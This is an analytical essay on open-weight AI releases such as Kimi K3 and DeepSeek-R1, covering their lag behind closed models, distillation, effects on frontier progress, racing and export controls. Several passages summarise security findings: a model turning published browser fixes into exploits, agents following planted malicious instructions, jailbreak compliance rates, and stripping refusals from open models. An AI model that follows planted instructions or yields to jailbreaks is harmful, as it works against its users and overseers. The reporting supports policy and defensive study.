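Opponents of release can treat the same gap as a deadline, because in about six months anyone with enough hardware will be able to do what the best closed model can do today, and nobody will be able to take that ability back. Clark observes that most thinking about AI safety policy assumes a small number of companies whose models governments can supervise. He expects many good things from models like K3, but thinks their release undermines that assumption. If he is right, strict rules for closed companies only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and the natural conclusion for MIRI or PauseAI is that governments have to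 stop the training of dangerous models, because any closed model will soon have an open equivalent.

The leading open models in AISI's and Epoch's hacking comparisons all came from Chinese developers. An American or British ban on publishing weights would not have changed those figures, so the deadline set by the lag is a better argument for an international agreement than for a national ban.

### What defenders can do in about six months

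The lag has already been useful in software security. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write, test and release a fix, and users have to install it.

Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 this task with Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A victim would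 only have had to load a web page. Defenders who repair more flaws during the interval therefore also publish more of these clues.

Mozilla could reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. Owners of old hospital equipment or factory controllers have fewer options, because some of those machines rarely get updates. Under Commey's illustrative figures, a six-month head start has about a 60% chance of working for a typical defender, which seems plausible for a browser but optimistic for a factory. Defenders can keep using open models after the head start ends, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, but by then attackers have them too.

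No comparable measurement of the gap exists for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Epoch's general index gives a rough idea. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help amateurs make weapons, and two months after its release Alibaba published an open model that scored higher on the index. Open models took longer to catch up with OpenAI's o3, which Greenblatt thought might also be capable of giving such help. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score in January 2026.

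If general scores are any guide, the warning time for that level of ability ran out by the start of 2026. In Active Site's trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. This suggests that the loss of warning time mattered less than the companies had feared, though it isn't evidence that anyone was ready for it.

Six months would be far too short to build the pandemic-virus defences that Amodei expects to take years. Screening of DNA orders could plausibly be introduced in that time, because only the companies that make DNA would have to change. But a government would have to decide to require screening as soon as the closed model appeared, and a supplier in another country could still fill a refused order.

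## Whether open releases speed up frontier AI

Some opponents of open weights argue that publishing them brings dangerous AI sooner, which would leave less time to prepare for open and closed models alike. A release could speed up progress if rivals copy the developer's published methods, outsiders improve the model in ways the developer can use, cheap models attract more users and investment, or a strong release from one country makes others race. But free models could also slow progress by taking revenue from the companies that spend the most on training.

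An open release can help trailing developers catch up without advancing the frontier. If a company two years behind the leaders uses a release to get within six months of them, there is one more capable developer, but the world's best model is no better. The additional developer matters for misuse and makes agreements between developers harder to reach. It doesn't by itself bring an AI takeover closer, because the first system capable of one would presumably come from a leading developer. A release would hasten takeover only if it made the leaders move faster, either by giving them something useful or by making them afraid of losing their lead.

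If governments halted the leading companies, as PauseAI and MIRI want, the strongest developers outside the halt would become the frontier, and whatever they had learned from open releases would help them get past the point where the leaders stopped. People who hope for a halt therefore have more reason to worry about followers catching up than people who expect the race to continue.

### What weights reveal and what reports reveal

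Anyone who downloads a model's weights can learn its architecture, because running the model requires knowing how its parts fit together. They learn much less about how the developer trained it, such as which texts it chose, what tasks it used for reinforcement learning and which experiments failed. Developers explain those things in technical reports, if at all. A developer can publish weights with hardly any explanation, or publish a detailed paper and keep the weights private, so a ban on releasing weights would still let a lot of know-how spread.

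Weights alone might reveal some training details. Greenblatt suggests that someone could infer part of the data mix from the probabilities a model assigns to different texts. He doesn't consider this decisive, because most AI companies leak so much that rivals may learn the same things in other ways.

Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, traces how one technique spread from research into large models in *Kimi K3*, an essay on the launch of Moonshot's model of that name. Academics did much of the early work on the technique, Gated DeltaNet, which lets a model keep track of long texts with less computation. Its inventors published it in late 2024, and Lambert used it in one of Ai2's models. By mid-2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had a related design, and Moonshot had built K3 around a similar method of its own. The idea took about a year and a half to reach models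 of frontier size.

This is good evidence that methods spread quickly among open developers. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic learned anything, since neither discloses its current architecture. The technique also spread through published research, which a ban on releasing weights would not have restricted.

How much a leader would gain from a borrowed technique depends on how fast it is already improving. Suppose a release multiplies a leader's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms) by k, and effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year. The leader then reaches its next level of capability earlier by:

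ln k / ln g years

If each year the leader doubles its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, its effective computing power grows sixfold (g = 6). Borrowing a technique that raises efficiency by 20% would then save it about five weeks. Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency between K2 and K3 would save about six months, but only for a company still using methods like K2's.

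The leaders had probably found equivalents for many of Moonshot's improvements, though perhaps not all. Lambert thinks Chinese developers achieve far more per dollar than American ones, and a company that is short of chips has good reason to look for efficient methods that a richer one has overlooked. If Moonshot has found such methods, a detailed report from it could help OpenAI more than K3's place behind the leaders would suggest, though no published measurement shows whether it did.

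### Improvements by outsiders

The best evidence that outsiders respond to a release comes from *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), which combined records of more than 108,000 machine learning papers with data on the code published alongside them. Research activity among people who worked on language models rose significantly after Meta released LLaMA in 2023. Habibi presents this as a causal effect. However, Meta had shared LLaMA's code and training details only a week before the weights leaked, so it is hard to tell whether the weights or the earlier material mattered more. OpenAI also launched GPT-4 the same month, and the result depends on separating LLaMA's effect from general excitement about language models.

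More research also doesn't necessarily lead to a better frontier model. Habibi's other findings suggest that developers are least likely to release the models from which the leading companies could learn most. For every 10 points (on a 100-point scale) by which a model beat the best existing open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it. In Habibi's theory, a company weighs immediate sales against the improvements that outsiders would contribute, and a large lead makes the sales more attractive.

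Some people worried about AI have questioned the acceleration argument. Soon after xAI published the weights of its Grok model in March 2024, someone asked on LessWrong whether such releases hastened AGI. The questioner pointed out that neither Meta nor xAI seemed to have revealed an interesting new idea about architecture or training. One of the first commenters agreed, and was mainly concerned that weights would become very dangerous at some later level of capability and that developers had not said when they would stop publishing them.

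Another participant objected that outsiders had rapidly produced many improvements to Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, including ways to control a picture's layout, keep a character consistent across images, and merge several models into one. This participant expected language models to follow the same pattern, although the effects so far had been milder. The questioner thought that merging language models had achieved essentially nothing, and that people would have invented the useful software for AI agents anyway, using closed models through an API.

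The questioner also argued that open weights help safety research more than capabilities research, because safety researchers often need a finished model to examine, while people trying to make models more capable mostly need to know how to train them. This is a sensible argument about weights, but it does not apply to a technical report that explains how to train a better model.

One questioner described a case in which acceleration would matter a great deal, but thought it unlikely. If existing models are already close to AGI and mainly need better surrounding software, releasing weights lets far more people search for that software cheaply. This case is perhaps easier to believe now that models work for hours as agents, but closed companies also sell access to anyone who wants to build agents.

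Most participants in the exchange doubted that the releases of that period had sped up AGI much. The stronger objection was to the policy of publishing, because developers used to releasing everything might continue after their models became dangerous. A handful of commenters can't establish what the wider field believed, but the exchange shows that people could oppose open weights without accepting the acceleration argument.

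### Distillation

Distillation is the clearest way for a trailing developer to benefit from a leading one, and it works even if the leading developer publishes nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Moonshot's K3 later got its strongest results in the same areas, but that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

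Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, also explains why copying answers may not be enough. A model trained on another model's work sees what to do in the situations its teacher reached. When it makes a mistake of its own, it may find itself in a situation that the examples never covered. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance that it departs at least once in a task of T steps is:

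1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a distilled model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% in a ten-step task and 63% in a hundred-step task. A model trained by reinforcement learning practises recovering from its own errors, which the distilled model has not done. A developer can add this training after distilling, but it has to pay for it. Leading developers also make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking accounts that seem to be collecting data.

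An open model is easier to copy by training on its outputs, because nobody can close the copier's account or hide the model's reasoning. A strong open release is therefore more useful to other developers trying to catch up than a closed model of the same ability would be. The leading developers have much less to gain from copying a model weaker than their own.

Officials and researchers disagree about how much distillation contributed to K3. White House officials said Moonshot had stolen the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. Ball, the OpenAI official who called open weights "decelerationist", doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

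Whether open releases speed up frontier AI depends partly on how much original research their developers do. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick describes Chinese open models as students of American ones. If he is right, Chinese developers will find it hard to overtake American ones and will have few original methods to share. But if the Chinese developer Moonshot does much of its own research, its reports could help the leading companies, and it might eventually lead.

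### The argument that open weights slow AI down

In a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduces, Ball argued that open-weight models ultimately "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips. He was surprised that people who want faster AI support such models. He wrote that he might be fine with publishing models that add as much risk as K3 did, which he expected to make the world only slightly more dangerous, and he did not call for a ban.

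Lambert agrees that open models slow the leading companies by cutting the profits they can reinvest. Free alternatives also lower investors' estimates of what these companies will be worth in the long run, so investors provide less money for the next training run. Lambert regards the slowdown as a benefit because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. But he doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most highly valued companies. Greenblatt had made a similar suggestion in a footnote a year earlier and labelled it speculative.

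Ball's employer sells closed models, so he has an interest in people believing that free competitors hold back progress. onusoz sarcastically rejected that claim, implying that sharing knowledge speeds progress up. Both could be partly right, because shared knowledge helps followers while lower prices reduce what the leaders can spend.

There are signs that open models are putting pressure on prices. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that everyone in the field would welcome the pressure from Chinese models. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving the hardest 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

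K3 was not especially cheap to run. A standard set of tests cost $2,437 on K3, $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 on Claude Fable 5. K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model and produced them at less than half the speed of either rival. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that free weights still cost money to run, so competition can't push the price of using them to zero.

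Taboga's estimates track weekly usage, in trillions of tokens, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 |

The four companies' share fell from 64% to 23%, with nearly all of the drop in the last six months, but their traffic still grew almost fortyfold. Open models may have taken customers who would otherwise have paid the leaders, and may also have brought in work that nobody would have paid a closed model to do. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, found that some releases mostly drew users from existing models while others expanded the market. It also warns that the site's traffic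 comes disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps.

The leaders have lost less revenue than their share of tokens suggests. According to a study Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They charged an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, so they received about 97% of spending. At the same prices, a 23% share of tokens would still bring in about 70% of spending. This is only a rough guide, because prices have changed since then and the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, similarly found that large price differences didn't fully shift demand and that closed models kept their pricing power for the most important work.

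Spending on chips did not fall either. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper. But these figures can't show what would have happened without open models, and they end before K3. They are evidence against a strong version of Ball's claim, that open models halt investment, but are compatible with a weaker version, that open models slow its growth.

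A small slowdown could easily cancel a small acceleration. With the growth rates assumed earlier, a company that had to cut its training compute by 20% would reach its next level of capability about six and a half weeks late. If it also borrowed a technique that made its remaining compute 20% more effective, the net delay would be little more than a week. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger.

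### What investors seem to have expected

Judging by market prices, an indirect measure, investors seem to have thought that K3 mainly threatened other Chinese developers of open models rather than the leaders. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) fell 35.1% and shares in MiniMax fell 17.1%. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, futures linked to the value of OpenAI fell 5.0%, and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%.

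Taboga warns against attributing any of these changes to K3. They happened during an earnings season, a general fall in chip stocks and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The futures were traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers and sellers may have had a large effect on the price.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) examined how US government bond yields moved in the 15 trading days before and after each of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. In theory, yields should rise when investors expect much faster growth or the end of the world, because both make saving less worthwhile. The result could therefore mean that investors expect open releases to speed up AI.

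But the same reasoning would imply that closed releases slow AI down, even though most of the best models are closed. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also moved similarly around both kinds of release. Investors may instead have been reacting to who would profit, or to companies borrowing money to build on open models. The results can be read as causal only if developers chose their release dates independently of anything else that moves bond yields. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

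### Racing after Kimi K3

Releasing a strong open model could speed up frontier AI even if the leading companies learn nothing from it, because it could frighten them or their governments. A company that is nine months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still be first. If open releases help a rival get within four months, the same tests use up most of the lead. The company might then test less, which could bring dangerous models into use sooner even if research went no faster.

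Taboga reports that US companies responded to K3 with rapid product releases. This fits the race argument, but companies were already releasing models every few weeks, and a launch soon after a rival's may have been planned for months. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's launch of o3-mini, eleven days after DeepSeek's R1, as a response, but OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024. Thinking Machines, an American startup, released its first open model in the same week as K3, so it can't have built that model in reply.

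K3 revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Around the end of July, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a report that Lutnick had met several developers to discuss how American open models could reach parity with Chinese ones. Mowshowitz thought the restriction efforts and the meetings had the same cause. If officials regard the use of Chinese models as a security risk, they can stop people from using them, offer a better American alternative, or do both.

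In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI to compete with China, as Revell reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026).

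K3 can't be the only reason for this interest, because the government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had already called for leading open models "founded on American values" a year earlier. Support also had limits after K3. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies in August. Testimony and an advancing bill show that officials were interested, but not how much money the government would spend.

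Even a well-funded programme might not advance the frontier. A model that only matched the best Chinese open models would still be behind the best closed ones, and giving it away would put more pressure on the leading developers' prices. The effect could be different if the programme built enough computing power to compete with those developers. Ball says that when he worked in government, people lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups would train models and give them away. A data centre that large could also train frontier models if its managers chose to.

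Others responded to K3 by proposing to slow China instead. In a letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton called for strict export controls on advanced computing to "deny Communist China the frontier". Effective controls would slow Chinese developers, but might also push them to find and publish more efficient methods.

K3 also gave opponents of regulation a new argument. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Swanson (2026) said that two new Chinese open models should "jolt the U.S. out of its fashionable AI fears". If legislators abandoned safety rules for this reason, an open release would have helped speed up the leading developers without any of its technology reaching them. There was also pressure in the other direction that summer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face,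 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that developers would need to pace AI as it became more capable, and called an employee petition on the subject very important.

Open releases would most plausibly hasten a takeover by intensifying the race between the US and China, but much of this argument would apply to a closed Chinese model as well. Any Chinese model that came close to the best American ones would presumably alarm officials who fear losing to China. Open weights add the worry that American companies could run the model on their own machines and come to depend on it. That worry seems to be why the US government is interested in sponsoring open models, but the government would want to stay ahead at the frontier even without it.

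## The case of DeepSeek-R1

Much of the 2026 argument over Kimi K3 repeated an earlier one about R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Safety advocates drew at least four different lessons from R1 at the time, and events in the nearly two years since help show which were right.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, under the permissive MIT licence. It also released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made these by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them written by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek described the training method in a paper but withheld its data and some details.

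The model to beat was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. OpenAI showed users only o1's final answers.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a conventional model it had published a month earlier. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with one numerical answer or a programming task with test cases.
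2. Have it write 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Reward the attempts that reach the right answer and follow the required format.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

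If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model a lot.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning. Over about 5.3 million training attempts, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

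R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to V3 and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before repeating the reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned V3 on the 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. They used the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400 steps, because a model trained on them for too long got higher reward scores but became worse at programming.

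### The scores and the cost

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

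The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from China. R1 was about level with o1 on problems like those it was trained on and behind on factual knowledge. Dan Hendrycks wrote that China seemed to have "roughly caught up". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in *On DeepSeek's r1* and disagreed, because he thought R1 was not quite as good as o1 and OpenAI was about to release the stronger o3.

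The widely reported $6 million cost of R1 was in fact the approximate cost of the computing for V3, which DeepSeek had put at $5.6 million in December 2024, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes. Bank of America called the V3 figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek gave a figure for R1 itself only in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the paper. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

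The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3 and the team's trial runs on a smaller model. Neither figure includes the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been buying thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Dario Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion.

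A company starting from nothing would therefore need far more than $6 million. But a company that downloads a strong base model skips the largest expense, so its cost would be closer to $294,000. Mowshowitz argued in January that anyone who publishes a base model has now in effect published the reasoning version too, because so many groups can afford the second stage, which he then guessed had cost $2 million to $3 million.

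V3 and R1 are probably the best real example of MIRI's warning that a released model can become much more capable after its developer has tested it. V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME in December 2024. A month later, R1, which was built from the same weights, scored twice that. The example is limited because DeepSeek did the extra training itself, with a skilled team that knew V3 thoroughly.

### How others responded

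People began using the method within a week. In *Import AI 397* (2025), published on 27 January, Jack Clark of Anthropic pointed to a video of someone applying it to his own copy of Llama. By June, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) could cite an open-source system for this kind of training and several techniques for shortening the reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. Matching R1 is much harder than applying the method to a small model, however, because it also requires a base model as good as V3.

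Investors reacted to R1 by selling Nvidia, whose shares fell about 17%, the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, as NBC DFW reported. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's *A 'Wake-up Call' for AI* (2025) concluded that policymakers need to understand advanced models before companies deploy them.

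R1 had open weights, a published method and low prices, and it came from a Chinese company. It also showed users its reasoning, which Amodei suspected was a main reason for the attention. It is hard to tell from one release which of these features people were reacting to. But one release is enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that a leading company can keep rivals from catching up for years by hiding how its model works.

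### Whether anyone can contain the know-how

Clark concluded that the spread of powerful AI was now guaranteed. He was most struck that DeepSeek had turned ordinary models into good reasoners with just 800,000 examples. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by hiding o1's reasoning, but anyone could now generate such examples with R1. He called the release a "one-way ratchet" for AI capabilities worldwide. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligence, argued similarly in *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher*. He thought R1 relied on engineering tricks that other teams could easily copy, so any country's lead would last only months.

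The timing supports them, since DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance about four months after OpenAI previewed the model, without access to its weights or a description of its training.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling o1, as *DeepSeek Don't Panic* recounts. DeepSeek denied relying on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues say that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. But o1's hidden reasoning would have been hard to copy, and OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, according to *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*. If Chen is right, secrecy failed because a capable team worked out the method for itself.

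In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei attributed R1 to an unusual moment when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, but he expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as the leading companies spent hundreds of millions or billions.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks described earlier found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1, which fits Amodei's account. But several Chinese developers were still publishing reasoning models in 2026, typically a few months behind the leaders, so the higher cost has not stopped them. Clark and Leahy seem to have been right that methods spread quickly. R1 is weaker evidence that nothing can slow the spread of the most capable models, because building those also takes a lot of computing power.

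### Whether the release spread methods and intensified the race

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the first International AI Safety Report, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *International report warns against loss of control over AI*.

R1 gave smaller developers a working recipe, a model that could produce training examples, and six distilled models, some of which came close to OpenAI's o1-mini or beat it on particular tests. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025. It is much less clear that the leading developers learned anything about reasoning from R1, since OpenAI already had the method and its rivals were probably developing it too. Alibaba had also released an open reasoning model, a preview of QwQ, before R1 came out, so open developers would have had something to build on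 anyway.

Amodei thought the leading AI companies would soon adopt any of V3's efficiency improvements they hadn't already found and spend the savings on better models. If so, V3 probably did more than R1 to speed up frontier AI development, although it got less attention.

The evidence on racing is harder to read. The fall in Nvidia's shares suggests that investors at first expected companies to buy fewer chips. But *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever* reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 rose after V3 came out in December and did not fall back after R1. Large technology companies also kept their plans to spend more on data centres. This rules out a slump in demand, though the companies had made many of those plans before R1. Stargate, the huge American data centre project, became public in the same week as R1, too soon to have been a response.

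R1 probably encouraged more open releases. Stanford HAI reports that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, then began publishing weights. Chinese open-weight development was well under way before R1, but the attention DeepSeek received gave other companies an obvious reason to copy its strategy.

Amodei doubted that open weights explained much of the alarm in Washington. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that nearly everything in his essay would have been the same if DeepSeek had offered the model only through an API. He thought the important news was that a Chinese company had built a strong model. His argument is a good objection to blaming the race on the release of weights, but it does not apply to the spread of methods, because an API alone would not have let anyone download R1 or read how DeepSeek trained it.

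### Whether chips matter more than weights

Amodei argued in his essay that R1 made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came about a year after the American models, and he thought it was enough worse than them to halve the training cost again. On that trend, it should have cost about an eighth as much to train. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so $6 million for V3 was roughly what one would expect.

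The fourfold rate was his guess, and a 2020 paper from his team had put the gain from better algorithms at only 1.68-fold a year. V3 looks more impressive against a slower trend. But his main argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips. Smugglers might get tens of thousands into China, but probably not millions. He told ChinaTalk that if the controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it might spend six months of it making its models safe.

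R1 doesn't settle whether US export controls work. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to fall just within the first limits and that the US government banned in October 2023. RAND took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls had gaps and should be tighter. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had plenty of chips for a model like V3, so scarcity was not the main reason for its inventiveness.

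Readers of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, raised other problems. One expected China to steal the first extremely capable models almost immediately, in which case the controls would limit only how many copies it could run. Another found it strange that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero, perhaps DeepSeek's most important result.

Later events give better evidence that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. In May 2025 Clark said that a lack of computing power was DeepSeek's main handicap, according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because it had run out of capacity. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that the shortage also makes open weights more attractive, because a company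 that publishes its model can rely on other people's computers to run it. Export controls may therefore both slow Chinese developers and give them another reason to publish weights.

Amodei's ranking makes sense for someone who mainly fears that China will gain a military advantage. It is less useful to someone who worries about misuse, because a criminal in Europe who has downloaded a model doesn't need a million chips. Amodei accepted part of this even then, calling the availability of weights only "mostly" a red herring and saying he would not want a very powerful model given to China through theft or release.

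### A release without a catastrophe

R1 was a strong model with weak safeguards, millions of people downloaded it, and no known catastrophe followed. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

The lack of a catastrophe since R1's release is strong evidence only against high estimates of the risk. If R1 had carried a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still have been about a 98% chance of reaching December 2026 without one. At 50% a year, that chance would have been only 27%, but few safety advocates predicted a risk that high. Mowshowitz thought R1 meaningfully raised the risk of catastrophe but guessed that society would muddle through, and he told his readers not to panic.

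His simple alternative explanation for why nothing terrible would happen was that R1 wasn't capable enough. R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little to train it for long software tasks. An attacker in 2026 can download models that can do both. R1's harmless record is a good reason to accept the release of other models about as capable, but a weak reason to accept the release of GLM-5.3.

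R1's safeguards don't explain why its release caused no disaster. Guo and colleagues found that 25.2% of its answers to 1,120 sensitive questions were unsafe, compared with 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate filter cut R1's figure to 8.5%, but only on DeepSeek's own service.

In September 2025, the US government published its own evaluation, in which CAISI compared R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to GovConExec, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

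The security results were worse. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that software agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Use of DeepSeek's models had still grown nearly 1,000% since January.

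The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It came out of Trump's AI Action Plan, and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The performance gap is also weak evidence of how R1 compared at its release, because GPT-5 came out more than six months later. And since gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, the results are a reason to prefer American models to DeepSeek's, but not to prefer closed models to open ones. It matters to a business that attackers can easily hijack its agents. But the 94% figure matters less to the danger of someone using a model to plan an attack than it seems to, because that person can strip the refusals from gpt-oss too.

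### Who changed their mind

Hardly any of the advocates seem to have changed position because of R1. Leahy already wanted a global ban and Amodei already wanted stronger export controls, and both said R1 strengthened their case. Mowshowitz admitted that his short-term plan had barely changed and added, "This should make you suspicious!" He explained that he had expected something like R1 eventually, so it affected how urgent the problem was more than what to do about it.

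Some people did change their emphasis. In May 2025 Clark called the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" and put R1 six to eight months behind the American leaders. This is compatible with his January argument, which was about how easily methods spread, not who was ahead. Amodei went from treating open weights as mostly a distraction to proposing, in July 2026, mandatory tests for powerful open and closed models. The main change was that models had become more capable, since he had already told ChinaTalk that open models were fine "up to some certain scale", a view he traced to his 2023 Senate testimony.

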